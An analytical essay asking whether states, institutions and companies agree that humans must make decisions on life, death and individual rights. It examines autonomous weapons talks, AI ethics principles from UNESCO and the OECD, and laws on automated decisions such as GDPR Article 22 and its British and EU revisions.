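# Is there an international consensus that humans must make decisions affecting life, death and individual rights?

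## What the claim says and how it can be tested

In debates over automation, human agency is the principle that a person, not a machine, makes a decision and answers for it. Governments, churches, campaign groups and technology companies invoke it most often where a mistake can take away someone's life or rights, such as in missile strikes, prison sentences, stopped benefits and refusals to pay for medical care. Software now has some part in all of these, so the principle appears in statutes, UN resolutions, military manuals and company terms of service.

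People who speak of an international consensus on human agency usually mean roughly that states, civil society and companies agree that humans must make the decisions that affect life, death and individual rights. This is the strong form of the claim. For it to be true, those who agree must include the actors who own the weapons and run the software. They must also agree that human decision-making is a duty, not just a preference, and that it requires more than being present while a program runs.

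Two weaker claims are often mistaken for the strong one. The first is that most of these actors agree but some important ones don't. The second is that they all accept a phrase, such as "human control", but interpret it differently. Two delegates illustrated the second in September 2026, during preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The conference reviews the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties under which the UN talks on autonomous weapons take place. Russia's delegate called human control an important element in complying with the law of armed conflict, then added that states should choose its forms and methods for themselves. Two speakers later, Austria's delegate said that humans must always remain in control. A tally of states in favour of human control would include both, although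 Russia saw no convincing case for any new restriction and Austria wanted to start negotiating one.

### Autonomous weapons and the people who use them

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is close to the definition in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (the expert group, or GGE on LAWS) settled on a longer definition on 4 September 2026. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

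Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recounts that several delegations had wanted only "select and engage", while a few insisted on "identify" as well. Each added function is another condition a weapon must meet before any rule about autonomous weapons applies to it.

A person can control an attack in roughly three ways. The most direct is to approve each attack. An operator picks the target, and the weapon may then track it, time the shot and steer itself in. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous, and includes "fire and forget" missiles if an operator chose what they are meant to hit. The second way is supervision, where the weapon picks targets and fires by itself but an operator can step in and stop it. Militaries want this for defending ships and bases against salvos that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each interception. The Pentagon's directive still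 classes such a weapon as autonomous, because the operator can stop an attack but didn't choose the target. The loosest way is for a commander to set limits beforehand on what to hit, where and for how long, then launch the weapon and take no further part.

In AI-assisted targeting, software proposes or ranks targets and a person formally approves the attack. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a weapon whose software cues and prioritises targets is still semi-autonomous, provided an operator retains the decision to select them. Formally, this gives people more control than they have with an autonomous weapon, but in practice the degree of control depends on the approver. An officer who quickly approves a long machine-made list may exercise less judgment than one who spends an hour working out the limits for an autonomous munition. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output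 even when it is wrong, makes this problem worse.

The line between the two is also less clear than it looks. The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the expert group's definition depends on what a combination of components can do. In a network where one sensor finds a vehicle, an analytical engine checks it and a launcher elsewhere fires, the sensor and the engine might both count as parts of an autonomous weapon, though neither is itself a weapon. Which components count could change from one attack to the next.

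### One munition under two formulas

Suppose a commander launches a munition that searches a ten-by-ten-kilometre area for thirty minutes and strikes any vehicle matching a stored profile, without anyone approving the strike.

The munition is an autonomous weapon by either definition. Under the Pentagon's directive, a particular model of tank is a type of target and not a "specific target group", so a commander who loads that model's profile has not selected a target. According to a United Nations transcript, the expert group's chair likewise said that the definition covers a system that itself determines which objects to attack within a class. If the commander had spotted one column of tanks and fired a homing missile timed so that its seeker would detect only that column, the weapon would have been semi-autonomous, because the commander would have chosen those particular tanks rather than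 a type of tank.

American policy requires that weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For this munition, the commander must be trained on what the system can and cannot do, and must launch it with appropriate care and within the law of war and the rules of engagement. The design has to keep its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and the munition must break off or prompt for further input if it can't. Other people exercise much of the judgment earlier. Three senior officials must approve a weapon like this before formal development and three again before fielding, with a legal review each time, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

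None of this requires anyone to approve the strike on a given vehicle. It is less clear whether someone must be able to call the strike off while the munition is in flight. The directive requires clear procedures for deactivating a system's functions, and the department's AI principles include the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways, but neither settles whether the munition needs a working radio link for the whole thirty minutes. The directive's glossary defines "operator" and "failure" but not "appropriate levels of human judgment". The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2023) called the reissued directive a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the phrase about human judgment had been central to the American position at the UN and that changing it would have been very significant, so the vagueness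 is unlikely to be an oversight.

Campaigners, the Red Cross and many states prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". No single authoritative text defines it, so we have to infer what it requires of the commander from what its supporters ask for.

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) treats users' functional understanding of a system as a key component of meaningful human control. For our commander, that would mean knowing how the matching works and when it goes wrong, including how mud, a tarpaulin or a civilian lorry built on the same chassis could affect it.

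They also ask for limits on the operation. The most detailed list is in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December working draft whose compromise wording was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It called for states to restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The munition's design already limits the first three. If it carries a single warhead, it can also make only one attack, though fifty launched together could make fifty. The draft also called for timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct mechanism. A timer that destroys the munition after thirty minutes would apparently be enough, even if nobody could recall the munition before then.

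The draft's harder requirement is that the people responsible can adequately anticipate the effects. The square covers 100 square kilometres. A vehicle moving at 60 km/h travels 30 kilometres in half an hour, so it could drive in from well outside after the launch and reach the far edge. A commander who surveyed the area carefully at the start may have little idea what is on its roads towards the end. This matters a great deal near a motorway but hardly at all over an empty desert front. Neither the draft nor the American directive sets a numerical limit on the area or duration of a search, so two officers could apply the same words in good faith and disagree about this launch.

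The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while. A weapon that learned the bus's appearance during that time would destroy it after it went back to carrying civilians. The ICRC would therefore accept a stored profile of a tank but reject one of a bus or a pickup truck, however small the square. It also wants a ban on weapons whose target profile represents people. That ban would not cover our munition, because its profile represents a vehicle, even though the crew would die.

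So a tank profile over an empty desert could well satisfy both formulas, even though no person would approve each attack. Türkiye has rejected on the record the view that meaningful human control requires such approval. Its delegate told the expert group that references to control and human judgment should not mean constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The formulas differ on the truck. Under the American one, Pentagon officials decide whether a truck profile leaves enough room for human judgment, and they might decide that it does, whereas the ICRC's proposal would not leave them that choice.

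### Three things that people call consensus

In everyday use, "consensus" means wide majority support. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that 76 states favour negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons, 70 of them parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Those 70 are about 55% of the treaty's parties, a majority but not yet a very wide one. Russia and the United States opposed such negotiations.

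In diplomacy, consensus more often means that no state objects, and the CCW adopts texts only on this basis. The expert group's report passed in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked the move to formal negotiations in November, and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. Russia's objection alone was enough to override a majority. The rule also makes it hard to tell what a text's adoption means. A state may stay silent because it believes in the text, because it is indifferent, or because the drafters have already removed whatever it would have objected to. According to Human Rights Watch, the final text of the September report lost its references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

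Lawyers distinguish consensus from a more demanding idea, a shared legal conviction. Customary international law forms when states follow a practice because they believe the law obliges them to, but a state can join a consensus without holding that belief. Türkiye did so on the day of the September report. Its delegate said in one statement that the country was ready to join, that its acceptance did not acknowledge settled customary rules, and that the words on control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law.

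Only this kind of conviction, or a treaty with the same effect, would justify the "must" in the strong claim. A majority vote for further talks is evidence of political support, and an unopposed report shows that every state could accept its wording.

### Soft law and binding law

Soft law means declarations, principles and pledges that state a standard but create no legal obligation. Binding law includes treaties, for the states that join them, as well as customary law and national statutes that courts can enforce. A contract also binds, but only its parties. The Pentagon's directive falls somewhere between, since officers have to follow it but the department that issued it can rewrite it. Governments sometimes turn soft law into treaties or statutes later, and plenty of binding law goes unenforced. A document's wording is a poor guide to whether it is binding. Türkiye's delegate said that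 "must" in the September text reflects duties only to the extent that each state already has them. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the later November agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding, after opposition from big arms producers including the United States and Russia.

### The four tests

Four questions help distinguish the strong claim from weaker, related claims. They apply equally to weapons treaties, data-protection statutes and company pledges.

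The first thing to check is which countries have joined. The number matters, but so does which countries have not. A promise never to field autonomous weapons restrains very little if only countries without them make it. The same is true of a promise about automated benefit decisions from a government that still does everything on paper.

The number of signatures shows how widely a text is supported, but not what it requires. Deleting provisions, for example, was part of how the September report got everyone's agreement. One way to check what a text requires is to take a concrete case, such as the munition, and ask what the commander would have to do differently. If the commander could still launch the same weapon at the same square with the same profile, the text has added nothing for that case, however many states support it.

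Whether a text binds its signatories is a separate question, because a precise and demanding text may have no legal force. The answer depends on whether there is a treaty, statute or contract, whether anyone has the power to enforce it, and what exceptions it contains. The Pentagon's directive, for example, allows its review to be waived for urgent military need, which is when a commander would most want to skip it.

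The last test is what the signatories did when keeping their word put them at a disadvantage. It might have meant responding more slowly under fire, losing a government contract, or paying caseworkers to read each file. This is the best evidence of whether anyone regards human agency as a duty. It is also the hardest to get, because armies keep their targeting procedures secret and an outsider who sees a wrecked vehicle usually can't tell whether a person chose the target. A breach doesn't prove that there was never a norm, because a government that hides or excuses what it did is treating the rule differently from one that openly rejects it.

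The claim that everyone accepts the same vague words has to pass only the first question. The claim that most actors agree needs a good result on the first question and a tolerable one on the second. The strong claim has to pass all four questions, with the same actors and on the same decisions.

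## General AI principles adopted by governments and institutions

People who see a consensus on human agency often cite general statements of AI ethics, which governments have been adopting since 2019. One of the most widely supported is the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. By UNESCO's count, all 193 of its member states adopted the text in November 2021. Few documents on any subject could do much better on the first of the four tests.

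### UNESCO and the words "as a rule"

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence directly addresses the question in two of its principles. The principle on human oversight states, "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." The principle on proportionality is broader and states that "final human determination should apply" to decisions that may involve life and death or have an impact that is "irreversible or difficult to reverse".

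In ordinary English, "as a rule" means "usually", and UNESCO's text neither lists exceptions nor gives a test for making one. The sentence before that phrase accepts that people may rely on AI "for reasons of efficacy" and treats the decision to cede control "in limited contexts" as a human one. The absolute limit in this wording is that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability.

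In the earlier example of a munition that searches a hundred square kilometres for half an hour, the commander has ceded control over each strike, but did so deliberately and in a limited context, and will answer for the result. A critic could say that the munition makes a life-and-death decision every time it matches a vehicle to its profile, and that the rule exists to prevent this. The Recommendation's wording fits both readings, so the commander could change nothing and still claim to have followed it. On the second test, it therefore adds very little for this case.

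UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence may not cover weapons at all. It covers ethical issues of AI only where they fall "within UNESCO's mandate", with particular emphasis on education, science, culture and communication. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), a few states wanted to mention unilateral coercive measures, such as sanctions that one country imposes on another, during the negotiations. The majority refused because these were matters of international law and security beyond UNESCO's mandate. A defence ministry could argue that missiles are outside the mandate for the same reason.

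The wording on medicine is much firmer than the wording on choosing targets. States should regulate AI in health care so that humans "always" make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, although software may assist them.

For other decisions about individuals, such as stopping a benefit, whether a person must decide depends largely on what counts as difficult to reverse. Suppose a welfare office's software suspends a family's housing payment. The office can restore the payment a month later, but by then the family may have lost its home. The software can decide alone if the relevant impact is the suspension, but a person has to decide if it is the eviction. The Recommendation doesn't specify which impact to consider or who makes that judgment, so in practice the welfare office probably would. It does say that after a decision affecting their rights, people should be able to learn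 the reasons and put their case to a staff member who can correct it.

UNESCO's text is stronger on who is responsible for a decision than on who makes it. It says states should ensure that they can always attribute responsibility to "physical persons or to existing legal entities", so a company or a ministry can be held responsible. Oversight can be public as well as individual. Delegates also strongly supported a clause against giving AI systems legal personality, which they saw as upholding human oversight. But Japan commented that there was no international consensus on legal personality for AI and that states shouldn't rule it out.

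### How 193 states came to agree

Delegates from 102 member states negotiated the text, a little over half of the number that later adopted it. They worked through more than 300 amendments in twelve days of consultations between the two formal sessions. Russia asked to add "on a voluntary basis" to the paragraph recommending that states apply the provisions. Several delegations thought this was already obvious, but everyone accepted the addition.

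The addition helped the states that wanted strong language, because the lack of legal force made firm wording easier to accept. When the talks turned to the duties of businesses, the delegates agreed not to weaken the text too much, since it was non-binding and now expressly voluntary. Earlier, when Russia and Iran wanted a paragraph on open data to refer to domestic legislation, a large majority had similarly seen no need for this in a non-binding document.

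The rapporteur recorded reservations from Russia, Iran, Japan, Singapore, the UK, Poland and Morocco on points ranging from whistle-blowers to the phrase "gender diversity", but none on either of the two sentences about life and death. This is some evidence that these governments accepted those sentences, because they were willing to object to much smaller things. But a government with an autonomous weapons programme had little reason to oppose a voluntary sentence that began "as a rule".

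States are also largely responsible for monitoring. They should evaluate their own AI policies, "according to their specific conditions", and "may wish to consider" setting up an ethics commission or an observatory. UNESCO can offer them methods for assessing a system's ethical impact and a country's readiness to govern AI. Russia objected even to this, arguing that evaluation was not UNESCO's job. Other delegations answered that UNESCO would work only with "interested Member States", a phrase they had already put into the text. The Recommendation creates no inspectorate, complaints procedure or penalty.

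### The United States and UNESCO

The United States was not one of the 193 and did not vote on the Recommendation. It had left UNESCO in 2018 and followed the drafting as a non-member observer, as did the Holy See. Israel, which left at the same time, was also not a member. The US rejoined in 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again. According to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025), the US remains a full member until its withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026.

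The Republic's *US says it's leaving UN cultural agency UNESCO again* reports that the State Department cited UNESCO's "divisive social and cultural causes" and its admission of Palestine as reasons for leaving, so the withdrawal should not be treated as a rejection of human control over AI. The Recommendation imposed no legal duties on the US, so leaving removes none. The withdrawal does affect the first test, because the country with the leading AI companies and the most powerful armed forces will again be outside the organisation whose text contains the clearest general statement on life-and-death decisions.

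### The OECD Principles

The US did adopt the other main set of principles, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the adopters as the OECD's 36 members at the time and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. By December 2023, according to the OECD, the principles had 46 adherents: 38 members and eight other countries, including Egypt, Singapore and Ukraine. China, Russia and India were not among them, but all three belong to the G20, whose leaders in June 2019 welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's.

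The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains its AI principles and which ministers revised in May 2024, has no clause on life-and-death decisions. Under the Recommendation, those who build and run AI should adopt safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight" that are appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art. Because human agency is only an example, a developer who chose a different safeguard could argue that it had complied. Even a developer who followed the example would only have to make human involvement possible, not have a person decide each case.

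The 2024 revision of the OECD AI Principles replaced the 2019 phrase "human determination" with "human agency and oversight", a change that the OECD's summary of the revisions doesn't mention. "Determination" suggests that a person makes the decision, whereas someone can oversee a system by checking a sample of its decisions once a month. I doubt the change matters much, because both phrases are only examples of a safeguard.

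The 2024 revision also put more emphasis on human override. If an AI system risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways, people should be able to override it, repair it or shut it down safely, "as appropriate". This allows people to intervene when something looks wrong, but does not require them to make the decisions. A bank could let software refuse loan applications without human involvement and still satisfy this provision, provided that staff could switch the software off.

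OECD recommendations are not legally binding, though adherents are expected to "do their best" to carry them out. An OECD committee must report on implementation by May 2029, five years after the revision, and at least every ten years after that. In its 2024 report, the committee concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation and that it remained "fully relevant". This is the OECD's general assessment of its own standard, and it doesn't show that any government kept a person in charge of a decision when automating it would have been cheaper.

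### The summits in Paris and New Delhi

Governments have also issued joint statements at a series of AI summits. In Paris in February 2025, India, China, the European Commission and over 50 other countries signed one on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, as Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reports. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. The statement called for AI that is human-centric, ethical, safe and trustworthy, but did not reserve any particular decision for people. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not pay enough attention to national security, while the US vice-president warned against excessive regulation in his summit speech. Neither country gave human agency as its reason for refusing.

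Both countries signed the New Delhi Declaration a year later, along with China, Russia, France and Germany (ThePrint, 2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) lists 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a total of 91, perhaps because others joined later.

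The New Delhi Declaration contained no concrete commitments and was mainly about how to spread the benefits of AI, so the growth in support from over 50 countries to 86 in a year, including both the United States and Russia, may not show growing agreement that humans must make these decisions. Its seven pillars cover such things as access to AI resources, economic growth, science, skills and trusted systems, and none is about who should make a decision. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes its principles as "inclusive, human-centric AI development", but "human-centric" is a much looser idea than human agency. For example, a hospital that let software allocate its intensive-care beds, with no doctor involved, could call the system human-centric if more patients survived.

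### Counting principles

By 2019, companies, governments and professional bodies had published so many sets of AI principles that researchers began counting which principles they contained. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena (2019) gathered 84 documents through web searches and coded them by hand under eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents (87%), and justice or fairness in 68 (81%). Freedom and autonomy appeared in 34 (40%) and was not among the five principles on which the researchers saw a global convergence.

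For *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues used a smaller, more selective sample of 36 prominent documents and sorted their principles into eight themes. All of the documents addressed fairness, 94% addressed transparency and explainability, and 69% addressed human control of technology.

The largest of the three studies, *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023) by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, reviewed 200 documents and sorted their contents into 17 principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in over 80% of the documents, and fairness appeared in about three quarters. Accountability ranked fifth, at about two thirds, and the category that included autonomy ranked below it.

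So even at face value, the counts are weaker evidence for human agency than for transparency or fairness. They are also dated, since all three samples predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and most of the current argument about what AI should be allowed to do. The OECD now keeps a database of national AI strategies and policies that governments and others can update. It is useful for finding out which countries are active, but a country can have many AI policies without reserving any decision for a person.

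### From counts to consensus

Even if a new study found human control in 95% of documents, that figure would be a poor measure of consensus, partly because the documents copy one another. The G20 principles come from the OECD's, and Fjeld and colleagues counted both. A list attached by UNESCO's negotiators shows that their experts drew on the OECD and G20 texts, as well as EU and Council of Europe work. Borrowing has continued since then. The OECD says that the EU, the Council of Europe, the US and the UN all use its definition of an AI system, so it underlies both soft law and binding law such as the EU's AI Act.

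Copied wording is some evidence of consensus, because a government that adopts another body's wording has at least decided that it is acceptable. But ten documents based on one draft do not amount to ten separate judgments that humans must decide, and a phrase can spread because it is convenient and nobody minds it.

The samples are lopsided too. Jobin and colleagues searched in English and four other European languages, and more than a third of their documents came from the US and the UK. African and South American countries had no documents of their own in the sample. MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* points out a similar gap in the OECD's principles, which most of Africa and the Asia-Pacific do not adhere to. UNESCO drew more widely. It chose the 24 experts who wrote its first draft from all its regions, and one paragraph on human interconnectedness drew on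 the southern African philosophy of Ubuntu. But a count of documents gives UNESCO's text, which 193 states adopted, the same weight as one company's web page.

The bigger difficulty is that the studies counted different things. Jobin and colleagues found autonomy in 40% of documents, while Fjeld and colleagues, within about a year, found human control in 69%. Part of the gap comes from the samples, but the categories also differ. Jobin and colleagues' category includes consent, privacy choices and freedom from manipulation, none of which requires a person to make a decision about anyone else. Fjeld and colleagues' theme includes human review of automated decisions, the ability to opt out of them, and unspecified forms of control. Corrêa and colleagues group autonomy with democratic values and technological sovereignty, meaning a country's independence from foreign technology.

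A survey of AI principles could show unanimous support for human control even if the principles promise different things. For example, four lenders could all promise human control. The first lets rejected applicants ask for a person to review the decision, the second lets applicants avoid the software if they ask in advance, the third lets engineers shut the system down when it goes wrong, and the fourth has a loan officer decide every application. A researcher classifying these promises could reasonably put all four in the same category, although only the fourth lender has a person making each decision. UNESCO's provision for correcting decisions resembles the first lender's promise, and the OECD's override clause resembles the third's.

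## Laws on automated decisions about individuals

People can rely on a statute in court, unlike the principles and declarations that governments have adopted since 2019. The relevant statutes cover automated decisions, which are decisions about a person that software makes without real human involvement, such as refusing a loan or stopping a benefit. Europe has had rules on these decisions for almost fifty years. These rules are probably the best evidence of how much human involvement legislators are willing to require.

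### From French law to the GDPR

France passed the first of these rules in January 1978, in its original data-protection law. A judge assessing someone's behaviour could not base a ruling even partly on an automated profile of that person. Officials and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. People could also find out and dispute the reasoning behind any automated processing used against them.

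Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data-protection directive required member states to grant everyone a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated evaluation of things such as their creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. It had no stricter rule for courts, and it let companies automate decisions about contracts if the customer got what they had asked for or had some way to put their case. The article led to little litigation.

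Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive and has applied directly across the EU since May 2018. The new article covers solely automated decisions whether or not the software evaluates someone's personality or conduct. It also added explicit consent as a ground for automating a decision.

### What Article 22 requires

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of €8,000. A credit agency's software estimates her chance of repaying at 91%. The lender's system rejects everyone below 93%, so it refuses her a few seconds later.

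Article 22 of the GDPR, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, applies when there is a decision, it is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The refusal seems to meet all three conditions. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The lender can still let software decide if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has given explicit consent. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. A person therefore has to look at her case only if she asks after the software has refused her. The lender in the previous section who reviewed rejected applications on request promised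 the same thing, but a regulator can now fine a lender who breaks that promise up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The exception for decisions authorised by law, which matters most to welfare and tax offices, is looser. The authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, but the article's minimum list, which includes human intervention, covers only contracts and consent. The preamble says that human intervention should be available in every case, but a preamble only guides interpretation. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, tells the public in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that safeguards "may include" human intervention. A parliament could therefore try to pass a law that lets software stop a family's housing payment, with some other safeguard instead. In France, however, the Constitutional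 Council ruled in 2018 that an agency could not base an administrative decision about an individual solely on an algorithm able to revise its own rules without the agency's control.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if an employee had clicked "confirm" on the woman's refusal without reading it, the lender could claim that a person had decided. In guidance endorsed in 2018, EU regulators rejected this argument and said that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, finding that human involvement in some decisions to cut off drivers was little more than symbolic. But experiments on automation bias have found that a reviewer with full authority may still defer to the software, and Article 22 has no test for such deference.

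The GDPR does not cover police work, but a separate EU directive sets a similar rule for police and prosecutors. They may make solely automated decisions with adverse effects only where a law authorises such decisions and provides at least a right to human intervention. Neither the GDPR nor the directive covers defence, including missile strikes.

### A credit score in court

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), began when a lender refused a loan to a German woman, identified as OQ, after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it gave her an outline but withheld the details as a trade secret.

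SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. Accepting this argument would have left a gap in the law, because the agency would not have had to justify or explain anything under Article 22, and the lender could not have explained the score without knowing how the agency had calculated it. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused loans to consumers with low scores.

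In the €8,000 example, the agency makes an automated decision when it produces the 91%, because the lender rejects everyone below the cut-off. If a loan officer instead read each file and approved a third of the applicants below 93%, the score would be one piece of evidence among several, and the agency would have a good argument that Article 22 didn't apply to it. The ruling sets no percentage, so national courts have to decide how heavily a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply to the agency. The ruling also leaves it unclear who should review the case, because the agency's staff can correct the applicant's score but can't grant her the loan, while the lender's staff can grant the loan but may know nothing about the score.

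The same judgment settled an older dispute over whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that individuals must invoke. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) describes both readings. If the article were only a right, a lender could automate every refusal until someone objected. The court called it a prohibition in principle, so a lender needs an exception before it starts, whether or not any customer objects.

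In February 2025 the court ruled on what the customer can find out. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. The blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) says that her credit score was good. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. The court thought that handing over the formula would not do this, but suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Our applicant might learn, for example, that with two more years at her present address she would have scored 94%. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or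 the court, which then weighs the agency's interests against the customer's.

Regulators enforce these rights, though the fines are modest. In 2025 Hamburg's data-protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 after software rejected credit-card applications from people with good credit and the company did not properly explain why.

### Versions outside the EU

Many of the data-protection laws other countries have passed since 2018 contain a version of this rule. Kenya's 2019 act is close to the European model. Under it, an organisation must tell people in writing that it has made a solely automated decision about them, and they can ask it to reconsider or to make a new decision that is not solely automated.

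Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people demand an explanation of any automated decision that has a major influence on their rights and interests, and refuse to let the organisation decide by automated means alone. On paper, this is stronger than the EU's rule in one respect, because it has no exception for contracts or consent. But it relies on individuals to object, so a Chinese lender can automate its refusals until they do. China is stricter about its courts. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court told judges that AI may assist them but must never decide cases in their place, which is close to the rule for courts that France adopted in 1978 and the EU left out of its own law.

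Since March 2024, people in South Korea have had the right to refuse fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, or to have them explained. The right to refuse does not apply where the decision rests on consent, a contract or a specific law. Korean administrative law separately allows agencies to issue fully automated decisions where a statute provides for them, unless the decision involves discretion. The idea is that a decision needs a person only if it requires judgment. This seems reasonable for a parking fine, but less so for a benefit with rigid eligibility rules and wrong input data.

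Brazil moved furthest away from requiring human review. Its 2018 data-protection law originally entitled people to have "a natural person" review a solely automated decision. A presidential decree removed those words that December, before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore human review in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the clause and Congress let the veto stand. In his veto message, Bolsonaro argued that human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups. He said it would also disrupt credit-risk analysis and reduce the supply of credit, and that even inflation would be affected. Brazilians can still request a review of an automated decision, but a program can carry it out.

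India's 2023 data-protection act contains no comparable right, and the United States has no general federal one. A 1970s statute requires American lenders to give applicants specific reasons when refusing them credit, but lenders need not involve a person in the decision.

Laws on automated decisions about individuals have spread widely, but they mostly give people a right to object or appeal. Under almost all of these laws, a lender could keep using software to refuse applicants, provided it had a process for handling complaints.

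### Britain replaces Article 22

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new articles, headed *Automated individual decision-making*, have been in force since February 2026.

A British organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to let software make a significant decision about someone, unless the decision relies on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. For other decisions, it can rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. It must still tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they want it.

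This changes little for the woman seeking €8,000, because a lender could often have relied on the contract exception. It matters more to an employer that wants software to discard 3,500 of 4,000 applications. The employer can now cite its interest in hiring efficiently, instead of having to argue that automation was necessary for entering into a contract with applicants it was rejecting.

Ministers said that the old rules were unclear and discouraged useful automation, and that the safeguards would remain. Campaigners such as the Open Rights Group replied that the change leaves individuals to notice that something went wrong and pursue it. Both descriptions are accurate, and the two sides disagree about how many people will complain.

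The British text is firmer than the European one in one respect, because it defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". A decision is therefore plainly still solely automated if an employee clicks "confirm" without reading it. But the text lets a minister specify by regulation which kinds of involvement are meaningful. In December 2025, six months after the act became law, the European Commission renewed its finding that British data protection was essentially equivalent to the EU's, which suggests that it did not consider a prior ban on automated decisions necessary.

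### The EU's own revision

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The draft replaced the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a rule that a decision "may be" solely automated where one of the three exceptions applies. It also allowed automation to count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise".

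This second change would make the larger practical difference. A credit union that gets six loan applications a week would struggle to show that it needs software to decide them, since its manager could read all six. Under the Commission's wording, the manager's ability to do so would no longer count against automating the decisions.

The Commission presented the change as a matter of legal certainty. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for data protection, told a conference in November 2026 that simplification "does not mean lowering standards or weakening protections" (Duball, 2026). The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) argued that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the proposal would make automated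 decisions easier where current law generally bans them.

The member states have changed their position at least once. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a February compromise that left Article 22 untouched, but in May the member states returned to a milder rewrite. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) restored the "right not to be subject" and kept the right to human intervention. It moved the sentence about contracts to the preamble, which says that the possibility of a human decision "does not prevent the controller" from automating. The credit union would still have an argument, though a weaker one than under the Commission's version. Barczentewicz, who supports the reform, complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that this change removed the Commission's most useful clarification from the binding text and left too much to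 the EU's data-protection board.

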